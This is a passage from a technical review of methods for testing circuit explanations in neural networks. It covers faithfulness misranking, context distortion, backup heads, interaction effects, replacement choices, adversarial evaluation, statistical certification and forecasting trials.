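In the resampling column, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs in the pretrained models are misranked, but most of these mistakes were small. The median mistake was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 were five points or more. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so in a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers out of 300. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse many of these orderings.

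Some of the mistakes also reflect a choice to compare answers rather than probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The first is much closer to the model's probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 compared with 0.49, but only the second gives the model's answer. If a pair of circuits differed in this way on many prompts, Geng and colleagues would count it as a mistake to rank the first higher on faithfulness, even though it better predicts how confident the model is.

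Changing the formula for faithfulness did not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues tried two other measures, based on the correct answers' lead over the alternatives in logits and in probabilities. Under resampling, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the discovered pairs in the pretrained models. Across the three kinds of replacement, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these it was worse by at least five points. Agreement between the measures is weak evidence that a ranking is correct, because all three are calculated from the same runs with the same signals replaced.

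### Judging one kind of intervention by another

Geng and colleagues' reference test also uses interventions, since they run the circuit on the test prompts and replace everything outside it with values from other prompts. The resampling column therefore compares two measurements of the same intervention family on different prompts. The other columns show whether a ranking from averages or zeros also holds under resampling. The circuits and their test results are the same in every column, so only the change of intervention family can explain the rise from 18.0% to 41.2% in the rate for discovered circuits in the pretrained models.

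This is direct evidence on whether a high score reflects only the kinds of intervention tried. A researcher who chose circuits by their score under zero ablation would often have chosen the wrong ones for resampling. The rate of misranking depends on which circuits are compared, and no kind of replacement was always the worst. In comparisons between the published circuit for the sentence task and edited versions of it, scores from replacement with averages misranked 33.9% of pairs, while scores from replacement with zeros misranked only 3.9%.

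The yardstick can also rate other circuits above the true one, a weakness that only networks with a known mechanism can reveal. In all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the intact network at least as often, on average, as the true circuit did. In one of them, the true circuit reached 97.8% agreement and all 30 of EAP-IG's circuits reached 100%. Zero ablation ranked the true circuit above each of the 30, and the yardstick counts all of these rankings as mistakes.

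The discovered circuits may well contain most of the true one. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each true component to turn a list of components into a list of connections. In one network, this expanded 30 listed connections to 587. A search allowed the same number of connections can include both the essential ones and some useful extras. Makou and colleagues note that keeping all outgoing connections is a weaker test than keeping only those a method identified, because components can use connections that nobody claimed were part of the circuit.

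Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. This is especially likely when the model rarely makes mistakes, since a circuit that solved the task in some other way would still nearly always agree with it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring the prompts that the model gets wrong separately, and giving credit on them only if the circuit returns the same wrong answer. It warns that although a circuit is less likely to match wrong answers by accident, matching them still doesn't establish that it recovers the mechanism.

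### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues trace many of the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit also receive signals from outside it. When a tester replaces those signals, the components compute on inputs they would not have received in the intact model. Faithfulness then partly measures how well the circuit works with the replacement signals.

Choosing between resampling and zeroing the signals from outside a circuit can reverse the ranking of two circuits, as an invented example shows. Suppose a component adds two signals and answers "yes" if the total is greater than 1. One signal comes from inside the circuit and is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The other comes from outside and is always 0.5. In the intact model the total is 1.5 or 0.5, so the answer is always right. Resampling leaves the outside signal at 0.5,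 so the circuit still scores 100%. Zeroing it makes the total 1 or 0, so the component always answers "no", and the circuit scores 50% if half the right answers are "yes". A cruder circuit that needs no outside signal and is right 75% of the time therefore scores lower than the first under resampling but higher under zeroing.

Resampling can also distort the context when the outside signal varies from prompt to prompt, because a value that suits one sentence may not suit another. To test how much the context matters, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits. In each pair, the test results differed by at least half a percentage point, and faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the test prompts. Half of the misrankings came from resampling, a quarter from averages, and a quarter from zeros.

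For each pair, they restored some of the signals from the intact model and checked whether the better circuit now ranked higher on faithfulness. They grouped the outside connections by the component that receives them, and restored 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 5% of the groups, with ten random selections at each level. If a selection reversed the ranking on the validation prompts, they tried it on the test prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant restoring the signals to a single component.

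These results show that a few outside signals can determine which circuit looks better, but not that the intact signals generally favour the better circuit. Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and they did not run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If restoring random signals reversed most of those rankings too, the 96 repairs would show little more than that the rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit can't compute on its own. In at least four of the InterpBench cases, the "repair" moved the true circuit below one discovered by EAP-IG, because the discovered circuit had the better test result.

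Geng and colleagues suggest that future circuit descriptions list the outside signals their components depend on. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, this would make an explanation deeper, because it states a background condition that the shorter version leaves unstated. In the invented example, "answer yes if the two signals add up to more than 1" predicts the results of both resampling and zeroing, while "copy the signal from inside the circuit" predicts only the results of resampling.

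### Every circuit in a tiny network

If a network has only a handful of neurons, a researcher can list and test every possible circuit, even though nobody fixed the mechanism in advance. The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?" (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger unruly abstractions, does this for XOR, the task for which Méloux and colleagues had already found many perfect explanations. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and it learned from inputs of 0 and 1 with random noise added.

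Several choices of neurons computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The best two, candidates 34 and 44, also behaved similarly on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10. In a second network, trained without noise, the tests did rank the circuits, but the rankings conflicted because one circuit handled noise better and another did better on out-of-range inputs.

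The blogger then set neurons inside the network to new values, either normal or extreme. Some of these neurons belonged to the circuit and others did not. For neurons in the circuit, the blogger compared the change in the full network's output with the change in the circuit's output. For neurons outside it, the circuit predicts no change in output.

| Neurons changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
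|---|---|---|
| In the circuit | Number 34 tracks the network slightly better | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Both of the best circuits pass | All circuits fail |

Only interventions that set the circuit's own neurons to normal values favoured one of the two candidates, and only by a small margin. Extreme values failed to separate them because the neurons use the tanh function, which flattens out for large values: tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(30) is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. Once an extreme value reaches the next layer, its neurons give nearly the same output whichever circuit they belong to, so agreement is easy to reach.

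A neuron outside the circuit can overwhelm everything else if it is set to an extreme value. The output is a sum over the last hidden layer, so any neuron in that layer with a connection to the output can have this effect if a tester sets it high enough. The blogger correctly concludes that the boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network leaks, but any circuit that excludes such a neuron would fail this test, however good the circuit was.

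The next post in the series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, distinguishes the candidates more clearly by treating the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its environment. The test runs the network on two inputs, called clean and corrupted, and moves values from one run to the other.

| Score | Intervention | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the circuit's clean values into the corrupted run | The clean answer returns |
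| Necessity | Put the circuit's corrupted values into the clean run | The clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | Put the environment's clean values into the corrupted run | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Put the environment's corrupted values into the clean run | The clean answer remains |

Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only number 34 got the top score for completeness and independence, which change the environment and let the circuit respond. Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but their results probably differ because the network recomputes whatever the tester has not overwritten. In the sufficiency test, the tester holds the circuit's values clean, and they can even correct later neurons outside it. In the independence test, corrupted values from outside can spread into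 the circuit, so a circuit that relies on its surroundings will fail.

The deciding evidence therefore came from the parts that the explanation leaves out, as it did when Gupta and colleagues found that excluded components influenced the network despite a perfect IIA. But several versions of circuit 34 with the same neurons and different connections still got the same scores. The tests overwrite whole neurons, so they provide little evidence about which connections matter. Replacing the signals on individual connections might separate these versions.

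### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as an easy case. They argue that a method won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models if it can't find the right circuit in a tiny network that performs one task. On this view, failures on these networks should count for much more than successes.

A method can fail for reasons peculiar to the benchmark. On InterpBench, ACDC found the true circuits significantly better than ordinary EAP and another gradient-based method. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right output. The gradient-based methods might do better in an ordinary network, where gradients are larger.

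The training also removes some of what makes large models hard to explain. It penalizes every component outside the circuit for influencing the answer, so the boundary of the circuit is unusually clean. GPT-2 small was trained without this penalty, and other heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Every InterpBench network also has a short description, because its designers began with one. So tests on these networks can't show how a score behaves when a model does something that no short program describes.

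Geng and colleagues found more misranking among discovered circuits in pretrained models than in InterpBench (18.0% compared with 8.7% under resampling). They don't attribute the difference to model size or to how researchers made the models, since the tasks, the sets of circuits and the number of ties also differed. They had no true circuits to compare with in the pretrained models, so a "worse" circuit there can only mean one that agrees less with the model's answers.

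These experiments are also limited because they score circuits, meaning sets of components and connections, rather than accounts of what the components compute. Two researchers who agreed on the circuit for counting x's, but disagreed about whether a head averages the marks or adds them up, would get the same faithfulness score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits back to the program variables they implement and labels each component with its role. Researchers could use these labels to check whether the account that predicts more unseen interventions is also closer to the program.

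## Tests on circuits in pretrained language models

Researchers can't check a circuit from a pretrained language model against a known program. But the circuit implies results for many interventions that its discoverers never ran, and anyone with a copy of the model can run them. These tests vary which parts the tester removes, what replaces them, which sentences the model reads and which task it performs.

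### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness can't show whether the model contains a duplicate of it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. Someone who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, but would wrongly predict that removing C₁ from the model destroys the behaviour.

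Their completeness test looks for such errors. The tester picks a set K of components in the circuit C, removes K from both the circuit and the full model M, and compares the results:

incompleteness of C for K = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

F is the average difference between the two names' logits. In the imaginary model, removing K = C₁ leaves nothing in the circuit but leaves C₂ in the model, so the difference between F for the circuit and F for the model is large. For a complete circuit, this difference would be small for every possible K.

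The circuit for the sentence task has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They tried whole classes of heads, ten random sets, and ten sets from the step-by-step search. There were large differences, of up to 3.09 logits, only for the sets from the search.

A search for the worst case finds larger errors than a random sample would, so 3.09 is not an estimate of the typical error. But each F is an average over many sentences, so one odd sentence can't explain the failure. The damaging sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so Wang and colleagues could tell that their account was missing something but not what to add.

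They also checked for the opposite mistake, which is to include heads that do nothing. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, removing the head as well always changed the gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size.

Both tests cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact throughout, although they found that the model can't do the task with all the blocks after the first removed. Their explanation doesn't predict what would happen if those blocks were changed.

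### Backup heads and overdetermined causes

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the eight backup heads took over the copying, which shows why it is risky to predict the effect of a joint removal from the effects of single ones. Before the removal, four of the backup heads closely resembled name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work without them.

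Philosophers have discussed similar cases for decades, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies one of their standard examples to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so if we tested the throws by removing one at a time, we would conclude that neither rock mattered. The breaking is overdetermined, meaning that each rock was enough to cause it by itself.

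The same thing happens in a network if a component responds to the sum of two signals but its output can't exceed 1. Suppose each signal is 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A tester who adds up the single effects would wrongly predict that removing both changes nothing.

Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Mueller notes that preemption is easier to discover, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see which others take over. With simultaneous overdetermination, there may be no first component to find. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in language models, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Mueller thought that the contributions of several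 causes would more often add up, which makes each cause detectable.

One remedy is to add components as well as remove them. In the example with two signals, we could start with both at 0 and switch on just one. The output would change from 0 to 1, revealing a cause that removing one signal at a time did not reveal.

Mueller also warns about how people read circuit diagrams. An arrow in a circuit supports a prediction about the next component, but not necessarily about the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, head A may affect head B, and head B may affect the answer, while removing A leaves the answer unchanged.

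Keeping only components that affect the output can also leave some of their causes unexplained. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next item" with no apparent cause. Mueller searched for what activates this feature and found features for particular numbers, which led to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. Researchers can answer more what-if questions with the longer account, but the graph grows quickly if it includes every local influence.

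### How badly single patches predict joint ones

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured these problems in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences. The clean sentence in each pair is an ordinary example of the task, and the corrupted one contains three unrelated names. There are two natural ways to measure how much a head matters:

- Corrupt it: run the clean sentence, give the head its value from the corrupted one, and see how far the gap between the names falls.
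- Restore it: run the corrupted sentence, give the head its value from the clean one, and see how far the gap rises.

If the effects of all the heads simply added up, the two numbers would be equal. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

interaction = fall from corrupting − rise from restoring

For one of the name mover heads, restoring it raises the gap by 2.58 logits, but corrupting it lowers the gap by only 0.29, so the interaction is −2.28. This head is the most important of all 144 by one measure and ranks 12th by the other. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the head's effect with the rest of the model in different states.

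The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Corrupting one in a clean run can substantially impair the model's performance, but restoring one has almost no effect because the rest of the model is still processing a sentence with no repeated name. Selecting the 26 highest-ranked heads therefore misses part of the circuit under either ranking. Ranking by corruption places the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 15th and 128th. Ranking by restoration leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect or pass on the repetition.

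Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the size of an interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the change of sentence alters the head, how much it alters the signals that bypass the head, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero.

The choice of sentences is important because a tester who used only very similar clean and corrupted sentences could easily conclude that interactions don't matter. When the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking heads by corruption and by restoration gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

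Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench repository and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. So an explanation that adds up single effects could do well on these compiled networks but badly on a real language model.

The theory extends to groups. For two heads A and B,

effect of corrupting both = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

and a larger group has another term for every subset of two or more heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so nobody can measure all the terms. Their combined effect can be large, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they corrupted the circuit, everything outside it, and both together:

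| Heads corrupted | Fall in the gap between the names |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads, if the effects added up | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads, measured | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Corrupting the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. A prediction based only on measurements of these heads in the intact model would therefore get the direction of the second change wrong.

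The backup heads are also a mixed group in this respect. Once the name movers are gone, the effect of corrupting one backup head grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Another normally hurts the model by 0.36 but now helps it by 0.24. However, three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. This suggests that "backup" is too simple a description for these three, though it doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured only each head's direct effect on the output and used averages as replacements.

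Testing pairs can improve predictions, at least in small networks. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* trained a predictor on the effects of interventions in a synthetic network whose structure its designer knew. Training on 56 pairs instead of 4 cut the predictor's average error on untried interventions from 0.034 to 0.015. The predictor learned to recognize redundant parts, but not parts that matter only in combination.

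### What replaces the missing parts

Every test so far has needed a replacement for the parts it removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a tester has to make, including the replacement value, whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every position or only those the circuit specifies. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

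Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original test had replaced whole heads with averages at specific positions, and the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the names. Replacing connections instead raised the figure to nearly 150%, so the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, but their test replaced only whole heads and so left in place many connections that their diagram excluded.

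Using values from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score, and so did replacing values at every position. The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and the other method gives their circuit a substantially higher percentage.

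Scores also varied widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own gap is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

They found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function, and its score fell sharply when they tested the specific connections and positions that its discoverers had specified. The other helps a model name which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy dropped to zero when they used replacement values from other prompts instead of averages. Averages mostly erase information about the sport, while values from another prompt can push the model towards a wrong one. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where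 the model recalls the fact, so the drop doesn't refute them.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement signal partly defines the task. They show this with the compiled network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the network, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under the zeroing test. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zeroing signals but searched for it by swapping in signals from other inputs, and their three search methods seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both steps, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

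This is a strong argument against speaking of "the" circuit for a set of sentences without saying how to test it. It is less of a problem for a full explanation, because an account in which the connection carries positions that later parts depend on predicts both results.

### Searching for sentences on which a circuit fails

A tester can also search for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for the indirect-object, Python documentation and Greater-Than circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For all one million pairs, they replaced the values on connections outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs.

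| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the average divergences are high. If the model were certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%. The averages are high partly because this test is harder than the original one. Earlier tests paired sentences that differed only in their names, while here the corrupted sentence could also mention a different object and place.

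The worst cases are more informative than the averages because some form patterns. On the indirect-object task, many of them involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They didn't look for those parts, and their data included only eight objects, so other objects could be worse. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted input, which had a parameter named "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" even when the function it was documenting had no such parameter.

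The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even in each of its ten worst cases. Its failures could also have been explained in advance, because they occurred when the ordinary sentence had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few correct continuations, and the corrupted sentence had an early year, such as 01, which makes nearly every continuation correct.

The researchers also calculated how many cases a tester needs to sample to bound rare errors. If we draw 1,049 independent cases at random, the sixth-largest error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. It therefore bounds the circuit's error in all but 1% of cases from the same distribution. The bound doesn't cover objects that never appear in the data, as in the researchers' example where Mary has secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

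### Certainty about a score

Researchers usually watch the score as results come in, stop when it seems convincing, and run extra tests where they suspect a failure. Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity to keep the statistics valid when tests are run this way. The tester first states the input distribution, the intervention distribution and how each result will be scored.

Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true score, however often the tester checks. If the tester instead computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every 100 interventions and stopped as soon as the whole interval lay above 90%, each check would be another chance to stop on a lucky run, so the overall risk of a false claim could be much higher than 5%.

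One way to construct them is to divide the 5% risk among all possible looks. The nth look gets

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The risk is about 3.0% for the first look, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the risks add up to exactly 5%. The drawback is wide intervals.

Another way to compute the interval is to imagine a gambler who bets against a value of the score, say 90%. If 90% is the true score, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so we can rule out 90% if this happens. When nearly all the tests give the same result, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, so the interval shrinks much faster. In Asiaee's experiments, this method usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

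A tester may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the average gives each of them less weight so that the score still reflects the original distribution. In practice, this didn't reduce the number of tests needed. To show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, the better of two targeted methods needed 118 tests in the median run, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a good explanation, the targeted method needed 3,800 tests and random sampling needed 1,217.

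The most striking results come from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and Asiaee made simplified versions that kept between 64 and 256 of them or merged them into that many. To test a version, Asiaee took two images and swapped each retained unit's value from one to the other with a fixed probability, made the matching change in the original network, and checked whether both chose the same digit. These are the scores for three versions with 256 units:

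| How the simplified version was made | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At the lower probability, it took only 93 tests to certify that the version with merged units scored above 90%, and 342 to certify that it scored above 95%. At the higher probability, no simplified version reached 90%. Both sets of results are correct, and more tests would only make them more precise.

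It isn't clear how much of the drop reflects a failure to capture the network's computation. At a swap probability of 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change, and the chosen digit may often stay the same, in which case predicting no change would do well. At 0.5, half of the retained units carry each image. In the versions that only remove units, this creates a near tie that doesn't exist in the original network, where about 384 of the 512 units still carry the first image. A simplified version would probably disagree with the original in many such cases even if it had kept the most important units. No real image produces these mixtures, either. Still, an explanation that predicts the results of small swaps but fails on large ones has a limited range of invariance, which the first column alone would not have shown.

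The scoring method made no detectable difference when the swap probability was 0.2 or lower. At 0.5, Asiaee gave one simplified version a score of 0.674 by comparing only the chosen digits and 0.578 by comparing the full set of probabilities.

Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The score was the percentage of the gap between the names that returned when the circuit's heads were restored during a run on a corrupted sentence. Scores were capped at 100%.

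| Heads in the circuit | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 0.972 |

After 2,000 tests, the narrower intervals extended about 0.005 on either side of each score. This precision does not establish which mechanism the model uses, and the scores barely differ between circuits. The smallest circuit contains only name mover heads, and restoring them restores the answer regardless of which heads worked it out. This resembles swapping a model's entire hidden vector after the answer has been determined, which gave perfect but uninformative scores on the shared benchmark. To distinguish a circuit that includes the earlier steps, a tester would have to change the inputs to those steps and check whether the name movers respond as predicted.

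### Circuits that matter for every task

A circuit for addition should presumably matter more for addition than for answering science questions. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested this with six tasks and five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated which 10% of the model's parts mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on new examples from all six tasks.

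They measured specificity by how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses, on average, when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's. They made some circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and others from single neurons. To find the circuits, they used EAP-IG, which Geng and colleagues also used, and RelP, which traces relevance backwards from the output.

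| Circuit made of | Search method | Extra loss on its own task | Share of an example's parts that the task's circuit covers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Whole components | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The circuits made of whole components are stable from one example to the next, but they are hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit usually does about as much damage. The components do matter, since on most tasks removing them hurt more than removing a random set of the same size and type. But they seem to support many tasks at once, so we learn little about how the model does a particular task by removing them.

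In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that much of this shared core is general-purpose. They also removed only the components in one task's circuit that were absent from another's. Removing such components from the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, the removal hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, or more.

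The neuron circuits are much more specific, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all. But few of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most others.

Setting parts to zero may exaggerate the damage, but Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced the parts with averages. The choice of search method had a larger effect. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. An analyst comparing circuits by their components could therefore learn more about the search method than about the task.

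These experiments measure how removing a circuit affects the model's other behavior, which tests on a single task leave out. A circuit that isn't specific to one task can still be part of a correct explanation, since several tasks may use the same components. But the explanation then has to describe what the shared components do for the task being explained, so listing the important components isn't enough.

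### Perturbing attribution graphs

Li and Subramani tested circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. These circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so in this test features were not much of a compromise between components and neurons.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use features differently. Each graph describes how a model handles one prompt. To build it, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and every later one. The graph shows which active features influence one another and the answer.

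Since the graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers check it by perturbing the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and see whether other features and the answer change as the graph implies. This tests a particular graph rather than forecasting which of many features will steer a model. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph includes a step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

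Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent computation that takes several steps. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A transcoder can imitate both layers with a single feature for Dallas, which adds "Texas" to the first output and "Austin" to the second. Training favours this shortcut because it rewards using fewer active features. The answer is still right, but the graph shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin that the model doesn't have.

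Removing "Texas" from the model's internal values after the first of these layers could expose the mistake, because the model would no longer answer "Austin", while the graph implies that nothing would change. But the graph has no separate feature for Texas, so a tester who perturbs only the features it contains would never try this. Suppressing the Dallas feature would not expose the mistake, because "Austin" would disappear, as the incorrect graph predicts.

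## Forecasting trials: does the explanation help anyone predict?

In most of the tests so far, the prediction came from a program that someone could run, or from a rule as simple as "replacing the rest changes nothing". But circuit explanations are often partly in words, and a person or another model has to work out what they imply for a new experiment. These readers might have guessed the result anyway from what they already knew. In a forecasting trial, two predictors therefore predict the same result before either has seen it, and only one of them gets the explanation.

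### From simulatability to uplift

Researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict an AI model's behavior, a property they call simulatability. In the test described by *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), people read an explanation of a model's answer to one input and try to predict its answer to a similar one. In 2020, Hase and colleagues measured how much having the explanation improved the accuracy of these predictions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested language models' explanations of their own answers. They found no correlation between how convincing people found the explanations and how well people could use them to predict the model. But they didn't measure accuracy without the explanation, so people could also have relied on general knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing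 their weights. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, a reader also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, went back to measuring the gain, and divided it by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% of the time with it, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%. A negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

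In one study, 18 language models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five models then predicted each decision on a similar case that differed in one or two details. The explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women traded places.

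These explanations are a model's own accounts of its decisions and don't come from examining its internals. But researchers can use the same comparison to test tools that do examine a model's internals.

### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial using CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviours in a language model and investigates them by editing the prompt. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. For example, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

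CHIVE takes most of its prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. The investigator then edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the original model responds another 30 times, and a separate model answers the question for every response. The effect of the edit is the change in how often the behaviour occurs.

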